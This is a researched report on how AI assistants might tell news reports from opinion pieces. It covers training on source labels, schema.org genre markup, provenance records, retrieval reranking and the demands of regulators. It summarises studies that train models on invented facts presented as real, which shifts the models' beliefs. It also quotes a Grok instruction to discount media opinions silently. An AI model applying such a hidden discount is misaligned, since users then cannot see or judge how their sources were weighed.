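*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, describes existing models trained with source information as small proofs of concept that lack modern post-training. Post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, could strengthen or override what the model has learned about sources. Gao and colleagues say they didn't study how post-training interacts with training on source information.

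### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

A model could also learn to name the document behind a claim. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this without a search engine. They added an identifier to each training document and continued training an existing model on the documents and identifiers together. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about some of the documents and end each answer with the right identifier, and tested whether it could cite the other documents.

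The 100,000 documents contained facts about fictional people, such as where they studied or worked. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Khalifa and colleagues report that the models attributed facts reasonably well without becoming much worse at predicting text. For this to work, they had to show the models each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time.

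They also had to stop the model from reading across document boundaries. Training software often packs several documents into one sequence, and in early tests the model linked an identifier to facts from a neighbouring document. The model could likewise link a genre label to the wrong text if an editorial and a report shared a sequence.

These identifiers are not web addresses or genre labels, but if a model cited an editorial's identifier, a program could look up the document and mark the claim as opinion. News would be a harder test. Each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, while hundreds of articles may repeat a claim about food prices. The model would have to choose which to cite, and its choice could make a columnist's claim look like a reporter's.

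### Training on one genre at a time

Some web collections have genre labels. The second version of HPLT, an open multilingual collection, has labels from a classifier that recognises nine main "registers", the linguists' term for kinds of text, and 25 narrower ones. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used these labels to study how each kind of text affects a model. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on English text from one register or a mixture of registers, then tested them on common sense, science and general knowledge.

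| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered mixture from HPLT | 45.7% |
| Opinion only | 44.7% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |
| Instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative | 47.2% |

The model trained on opinion text beat the one trained on news by almost three points, and adding opinion text to a mixture of instructions and descriptions produced the best model. Opinion text was especially useful for tests of social situations and common sense. The news model was weak overall but did comparatively well on MMLU, which tests subjects such as politics and business.

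These results don't show that newspaper columns are more reliable than reports, because the opinion class includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, and the tests have little to do with current events. A model could learn a lot about everyday life from restaurant reviews and still repeat a columnist's claim about tariffs as fact, but the researchers didn't test whether it would.

Myntti and colleagues used the genre labels only to select the text, so the training data did not include them. HPLT has roughly 400 billion tokens each of English news and opinion, which would be enough to train a small model with the labels included. The labels would contain errors, and a page can have several or none, but a genre label would distinguish opinion from reporting more directly than a domain does.

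A model can also learn a genre's patterns without any label. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on both Wikipedia and novels. The version without novels was better overall at predicting words in Wikipedia articles, but training on novels improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could".

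### Whether models learn to trust reliable sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model learned on its own to give slightly more weight to a reliable source. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned the model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for its source. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with one source's definitions and always contradicted the other's.

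The model then read new definitions with the same tags, this time without questions and answers showing which were right. It did better on questions about the new aliases when their definitions came from the source that had been right before. The effect was stronger in larger models.

For news, this would require some visible sign of the source. If reports and columns look different, and other documents confirm the reports more often, a model might absorb more from text that reads like a report. But the experiments used artificial data, and the researchers leave open whether the effect occurs with the data developers normally use.

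The effect can also lead a model to absorb errors. In one version, each tag was a good guide to accuracy except in 5% of cases. The model absorbed wrong definitions from the mostly reliable source more than right ones from the mostly unreliable source. A respected newspaper's mistake could likewise have more influence than a correct statement on an obscure blog.

When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable source's tag. The researchers can't explain this. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to trust the reliable one.

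The model may learn more from one source without retaining where a claim came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to identify which tag had come with an alias. The classifiers failed in the standard set-up but succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition, so even word order can affect whether the model retains the source. A model that doesn't retain the source might be more confident in a claim from a news report but unable to identify a news report as the source.

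*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar test in which two sources make conflicting claims about what various chatbots do. For some of the chatbots, the training text includes demonstrations that show which source is right. Opinions seldom come with such evidence.

Schuster and colleagues found that models also favour some kinds of source over others when answering from conflicting texts. This shows how a model uses a source it can see, but not whether it remembers where its training text came from.

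### Claims from false and fictional documents

Articles often repeat a claim in order to deny it, and a model that learns the claim but not the denial could present the claim as fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small related test in which they replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model named the person more readily if the training statement had used "is" rather than "is not". On questions about facts such as the country where the person lived, "is" had no such advantage. The denial therefore had a limited effect, although the model may have learned too little from either kind of statement to answer the harder questions.

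Models can also learn the content of fiction. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that training on fictional documents improved models' answers to questions about those documents, while training on ordinary web text did not. This doesn't mean that the models took the stories to be true, since a reader can give Sherlock Holmes's address without believing that he existed.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests more directly whether a model confuses fiction with reality. The researchers trained models on documents that confidently described invented things and didn't mark them as false. They then asked whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated the probability of "real" for each:

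p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They subtracted the average for fictional things from the average for real things of the same type. A difference of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none. For invented things, the difference fell from 0.938 before training to 0.620 afterwards, and the models gave them an average 34% probability of being real. For well-known fiction, the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, perhaps because the models had already read so much about it.

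Opinion pieces can sound just as confident as the experiment's documents, and ordinary training often removes their labels. The experiment therefore gives some reason to worry that a model will absorb a columnist's unsupported claim as fact. It doesn't show whether a label such as "opinion" or "satire" would prevent this, because all the documents presented invented claims as real.

### What developers disclose

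Open datasets include some of the relevant information. FineWeb-Edu gives each page's full URL and a score for its educational value, and HPLT gives each document's register. Gao and colleagues released their models, data and code, so others can see exactly how the domain names appeared in training.

A dataset's documentation can't show whether a particular model was trained on the web addresses or labels, since a developer can remove them before training. To judge whether a model had a chance to learn the difference between a newspaper's opinion pages and its news, an outsider would most need to know whether the training text included full addresses or only domains, whether these were attached to every part of a long article, and how much of the text had no source information.

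## Can publishers' labels carry the distinction through to the answer?

Publishers can label an article as opinion in machine-readable code, and an assistant that kept the label could write "according to an editorial". But few news sites appear to use the specific label for opinion, and it can be lost at several points between the page and the answer. Researchers have tested ways of passing other source information to models, with mixed results.

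### Labels in a page's code

Many news sites embed source-type metadata in their pages, meaning machine-readable information about what kind of document a text is and where it came from. A common way to write it is schema.org, a shared vocabulary that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex developed in 2011. The code for an editorial in the invented Courier might include these lines:

```
"@type": "OpinionNewsArticle",
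"headline": "The tariff formula is flawed",
"articleSection": "Opinion",
"genre": "Opinion",
"author": { "@type": "Organization", "name": "The Courier" }
```

The first line gives the type of article, and the last shows that the view is the newspaper's own. A column would name its writer there instead. An assistant that received these lines would have enough information to write "The Courier's editorial calls the formula flawed".

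*Markup for News*, schema.org's guide for publishers, lists several types of article, including OpinionNewsArticle and ReportageNewsArticle. MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, reproduces the definition of the first, and World Of Taxonomy, a collection of classification systems, reproduces the definition of the second. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, has a list of more than 50 genre codes, and a publisher can put one in schema.org's "genre" field.

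| schema.org type | What it covers | Closest IPTC genre |
|---|---|---|
| NewsArticle | Articles that report news or help readers understand it | No single code |
| ReportageNewsArticle | Reporting of facts that the author observed or verified, with little of the author's opinion | No single code |
| AnalysisNewsArticle | News articles that analyse events | Analysis |
| OpinionNewsArticle | Articles that mainly express opinions, such as columns | Opinion |
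| SatiricalArticle | Satire | Satire |

OpinionNewsArticle is a subtype of NewsArticle, so an editorial can correctly carry either label. The guide accepts NewsArticle even for an article that mixes opinion with factual claims. A program that takes "NewsArticle" to mean "news report" will therefore misclassify editorials correctly labeled this way. The still broader type, Article, has the same problem. In a 2018 discussion of schema.org, preserved in an email from Guidry, another participant, Michael Andrews, observed that the definition of Article does not require objectivity and that entire magazines consist of commentary.

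The narrower types come largely from the Trust Project, a group of news organisations that agreed on eight "Trust Indicators" for their sites. One indicator, "Type of Work", uses labels to separate opinion, analysis and sponsored content from news reports, according to *The Trust Project launches transparency standards*. Bulldog Reporter says the indicators also appear in the site's code so that platforms can read them. The Trust Project's *Resources* tells readers to look for labels with clear definitions.

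Schema.org still lists the narrower types as "pending", meaning they await wider review and feedback from users. It also acknowledges in its guide that it has not fully addressed radio and television. For now, it suggests adding an article type to the code for a radio clip. Radio France could use a similar label for a satirical segment like the one Gemini treated as evidence about Elon Musk.

### What Content Credentials record

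Content Credentials are a different kind of label: a signed record that a camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches to a file, most often an image or video. The record can show who signed it, which tool made the file and what edits followed. The signature lets software detect later tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the technical standard.

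Provenance is the record of where content came from and how it changed, and it doesn't include genre. C2PA records can describe a file's origin using IPTC's Digital Source Type list, which distinguishes, for example, a photograph from an AI-generated image. Dublin Core's *IPTC NewsCodes* lists this vocabulary separately from the one for genre. If one journalist at the Courier types an editorial and another types a news report, both texts have the same kind of origin.

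A publisher could add "opinion" to the signed record as a custom field, which the standard permits. Nobody could then change the label without breaking the signature. But another website could still copy the text without the record, and an assistant would need software that looks for the field.

### How many publishers use the labels

For *How the Top 50 US News Sites Handle Their Own JSON-LD* (2026), a developer extracted the schema.org code from one recent article on each of 50 popular American news sites. Forty-six sites used NewsArticle as the main type. Only RealClearPolitics used OpinionNewsArticle, and no site used ReportageNewsArticle as its main type, although many of the articles were presumably reports.

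The count shows that a program can't rely on news reports to carry the specific label for reporting. The block of code on the BBC's article, for example, gives the type as NewsArticle and the author as "BBC Staff", with no section or genre. The count doesn't show how many sites label their columns as opinion, because the developer didn't deliberately select opinion pieces.

Google's data cover far more sites but in less detail. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduced monthly figures on how many web domains use each schema.org term. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that between 100,000 and 1 million domains used NewsArticle in May 2026. *About Usage Statistics* explains that a site counts once for a term whether it uses the term on one page or a hundred, so the figures don't show what share of a newspaper's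 columns have a label. To find out how often publishers use the types correctly, someone would have to read a sample of articles and compare each with its code.

The section name may be a more common clue. According to Schema.org's page on *articleSection*, between 1 million and 10 million domains used the property in July 2026. A value of "Opinion" would be informative, but many section names, such as "Sports", don't separate a match report from a column about the manager.

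Publishing software often determines which labels a site uses. Ivancsics, Washington and colleagues (2023), in *The Invisible Infrastructures of Online Visibility*, examined 2,226 stories from 742 American news organisations. When organisations used the same publishing system, 80% of the attributes in the code were the same, regardless of the publisher or its audience. According to Yoast, which makes a popular add-on for WordPress sites, its news software marks an article as NewsArticle once the site chooses the news format, and changes the type to OpinionNewsArticle only if someone selects that subtype. A site can also choose a subtype for a whole category of posts, so a newspaper that keeps its columns in a separate category could label them all with one setting.

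### Where the label can get lost

Suppose the Courier labels its editorial correctly. The label still has to survive each of these steps before it can affect an assistant's answer:

| Step | What can go wrong | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Republication | Another site prints the editorial with its own code | Often only NewsArticle |
| Text extraction | Software keeps the visible text and discards the code | Perhaps the word "Opinion" above the headline |
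| Storage | A database keeps only the broad type | NewsArticle |
| Splitting | The label stays with the first passage | A middle passage with no label |
| Writing | The model receives the label but ignores it | "The tariff formula is flawed" |
| Display | The link shows only the outlet's name | "The Courier" |

The publisher can control some republication through its contracts, but none of the other steps. The developer could prevent most of the other losses by copying the label onto every passage. A passage from the middle of the editorial would then reach the model with a line such as "Editorial, the Courier" above it. This would add a few words to each passage.

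Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial assistant uses publishers' labels. Google gives site owners more guidance than most companies do, but that guidance doesn't settle the question. Google's *AI features*, from 2025, says sites don't need special schema.org code to appear in AI Overviews or in AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. The 2026 version, *AI features and your website*, advises site owners to make sure the code matches the visible text.

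Labels could still have an effect even though Google doesn't require them. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Says AI Optimization Is Just SEO* says that both AI features rely directly on ordinary search. Google's *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data* says that article markup can help its systems understand what a page is and who wrote it. But none of the three types in the title separates opinion from reporting, and Google doesn't promise on that page that a label will reach the model that writes the answer.

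### Developers' rules for opinion

A model that receives a label also needs a rule for using it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, set an objective point of view as the default. On contested subjects, the model should fairly describe the significant views, particularly those with support from reputable sources. The document also says models should treat any instructions in web pages and attachments as information, not orders. A model that follows this rule wouldn't obey an editorial's instruction to condemn the tariff formula, but it could still repeat the editorial's judgement as fact.

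The published instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok dealt with opinion in the news more directly. In July 2025 they included the sentence "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and added that Grok didn't need to repeat this to the user. The rule at least distinguishes subjective viewpoints from other content, but it tells the model to distrust a view rather than to say who holds it. It could also apply to the opinion of Maria Lund, the invented economist, because Grok gets it from a newspaper. If Grok discounted her view without telling the user, the user couldn't judge whether that was right.

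It would be more useful to instruct models to attribute every opinion to the person or publication that holds it. Some experiments suggest that models can follow such instructions. When Liscio and colleagues told models to preserve an article's morally loaded words, the summaries contained significantly more quotations, including more with moral language. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, a general request for accuracy made summaries of medical research worse, so developers would need to test the wording.

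### Tests of source labels

Some researchers have used source labels to decide which documents reach the model at all. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a reliability weight, λ, and multiplied it by the document's similarity to the question:

score = similarity × λ

Suppose someone asks whether the tariff formula is flawed. The Courier's editorial has a similarity of 0.90 and a news report has 0.70, so an ordinary search puts the editorial first. If the search multiplies similarity by a weight of 0.6 for opinion pieces and 0.9 for reports, the editorial scores 0.54 and the report 0.63, so the report comes first.

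On a collection of 120 health documents, this method raised the average number of relevant results in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6 (a Precision@5 of 0.48 to 0.72). The researchers assumed that metadata would identify the unreliable sources, but the open web often doesn't provide it. Ranking opinion lower would also be a mistake when someone asks what the Courier's editorial argued.

Other researchers have given the model a description of each source. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues collected 611 factual claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. They tried removing documents from unreliable outlets, adding a credibility score to the ranking, and giving the model background on the outlet with each passage. They report that effective use of source credibility made the models significantly better at resolving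 the conflicts.

This background covered an outlet's accuracy, bias and history of misinformation, so a newspaper's editorials and reports would come with the same description. People can also trust a source too much because of the kind of outlet it is. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, including some that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

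More metadata doesn't always help. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, added information to retrieved passages one layer at a time. The table shows how each layer changed two GPT-4.1 models' scores on questions about facts that change over time, such as who held an office in 2019, and on questions that require combining several facts. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

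| Added to the passages | Facts that change over time | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion into short facts in JSON, a data format | −0.008 | −0.078 |
| Dates when each fact was true | +0.220 | −0.013 |
| Confidence scores and notes on conflicts | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| Source address, date of extraction and number of checks | −0.011 | +0.049 |
| Total | +0.196 | −0.032 |

Dates helped greatly when the model only had to match a fact to a year. Source details helped on the second set of questions, but about 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identification number. Converting to JSON lowered performance by more than the source details raised it. When the researchers replaced JSON with Markdown, a simpler text format, that loss disappeared. A developer might therefore do better to write "Editorial, the Courier" above a passage than to paste in the publisher's code.

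The prompt in this experiment named the metadata fields but didn't tell the models how to use them. Each question also had one correct answer, so the scores don't show whether source details would make a model attribute opinions more carefully. To test that, researchers would have to give a model the same editorial with and without its label, then count how many of the editorial's judgements the model attributes to their source.

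### Checking answers afterwards

A developer can also check an answer before showing it to the user, which is easier if the system has kept track of where each sentence came from. *Where did you get that?* (2025) compares summaries that GPT wrote directly with summaries that GPT produced by paraphrasing sentences a program had selected from the sources. Analysts found that an automatic tool could more often identify full support for the paraphrased sentences. The advantage appeared on three document collections, including one on cyber security and one on crises.

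*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method that ties each claim in a summary of several news articles to exact positions in the source text. A checking program could go to that position, read the words around it and look up the article's label. Its next step would depend on what it found:

- If the judgement is inside a quotation or follows a phrase such as "she said", the answer should name the speaker.
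- If it is in the writer's own words and the article is an opinion piece, the answer should name the columnist or, for an editorial, the newspaper.
- If it isn't in the source, the answer should leave it out.

The label matters only for the second rule. For the first, the program must still find the speaker, whose name may be several sentences away from the quotation. *Attributable by Construction* also warns that attribution shows only that a source supports a claim, not that the claim is true. Even when a source supports an opinion, the answer still needs to say whose opinion it is.

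### Whether readers would notice

An assistant could display the publisher's label beside its link, but many readers would probably miss it, as they tend to miss labels on articles. Many could use the help, since 32% of Americans in American Press Institute research said they find it difficult to tell news from opinion in the media.

A phrase in the answer, such as "the Courier's editorial argues", should be harder to overlook because readers see it with the claim. It also explains what the source is, and labels with such explanations were easier to remember in the experiments by Peacock and colleagues. Those experiments tested labels on articles, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI answers.

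### What publishers and regulators ask for

In May 2025, the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, published five principles for AI companies. The third is that the original news source behind AI-generated material should be "apparent and accessible to citizens". According to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN*, a later campaign calls for the source to be "visible and verifiable". An answer could meet both demands by linking to the Courier, even if it stated Lund's opinion without attributing it to anyone.

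The EBU toolkit goes further, stating that assistants should make clear which statements are opinions, convey them accurately, attribute them to the right people, and separate their own judgements from those of their sources. These standards apply to the answer itself, so a developer could meet them with labels, instructions, checks or some combination.

The toolkit is not binding, but the EBU and its members are also pressing EU and national regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. At the Geneva event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television, the EBU asked the United Nations to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules. Another participant, Fondation Abeona, asked for open standards that different systems can share, which is closer to what genre labels would need.

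Regulators have so far paid more attention to crediting publishers than to crediting speakers. In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to take practical steps to attribute publishers' content properly in its AI results. The European Union's AI Act requires some AI-generated text to be disclosed as such, but that disclosure doesn't tell readers whose opinions the text contains.

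### Objections to relying on labels

Publishers may use labels wrongly or inconsistently. In TVNewsCheck's *Trust Project Looks To Restore Faith In News*, a representative of the Trust Project complains that outlets are generally inconsistent in how they separate news, analysis, opinion and paid content. If search systems favoured articles labelled ReportageNewsArticle, some publishers would have a reason to use that label on opinion columns. A model that relied on the label would then be more likely to present a columnist's view as fact than if it had no label.

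Developers can reduce this risk by treating the two labels differently. A publisher gains little by labelling its reporting as opinion, so a program can usually accept an "opinion" label. It could check a "reportage" label against the section name, the visible text and a classifier. Even a small classifier such as CamemBERT correctly labelled about nine in ten articles from a newspaper it hadn't seen in training, which is accurate enough to find many suspicious labels.

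Labels also describe whole articles, so they can't identify the people an article quotes. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot how the Los Angeles fires started, Copilot said that climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires and attributed the claim to "an analysis by ZDFheute". The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A correct "news report" label on ZDF's article would not have prevented the error. IPTC has a code for quotations, but it applies to items that consist of one or two quoted sentences, not to quotations inside an article.

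Given this objection, labels cannot replace attribution, but there is still a case for using both. Attribution by name works when the text introduces a speaker. An editorial usually states the newspaper's own judgements without "said" or "according to", and the model can use the label to attribute them to the newspaper.

Outlets also disagree about analysis. IPTC defines it as data and conclusions from a journalist who has researched a story in depth, which sounds close to reporting. Schema.org lets a publisher label the same article as both ReportageNewsArticle and AnalysisNewsArticle. According to the schema.org text in MetaCPAN's *SemanticWeb::Schema::ReportageNewsArticle*, some articles combine several kinds, such as opinion, review and analysis.

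An assistant can attribute a conclusion without settling that disagreement. For example, it can write "in an analysis for the Courier, its trade correspondent concludes that the formula is flawed", which is accurate whether the reader thinks of analysis as news or opinion. The label doesn't show which statements in the analysis are conclusions and which are plain facts, such as the date the tariff took effect, so the assistant would still have to decide that itself.
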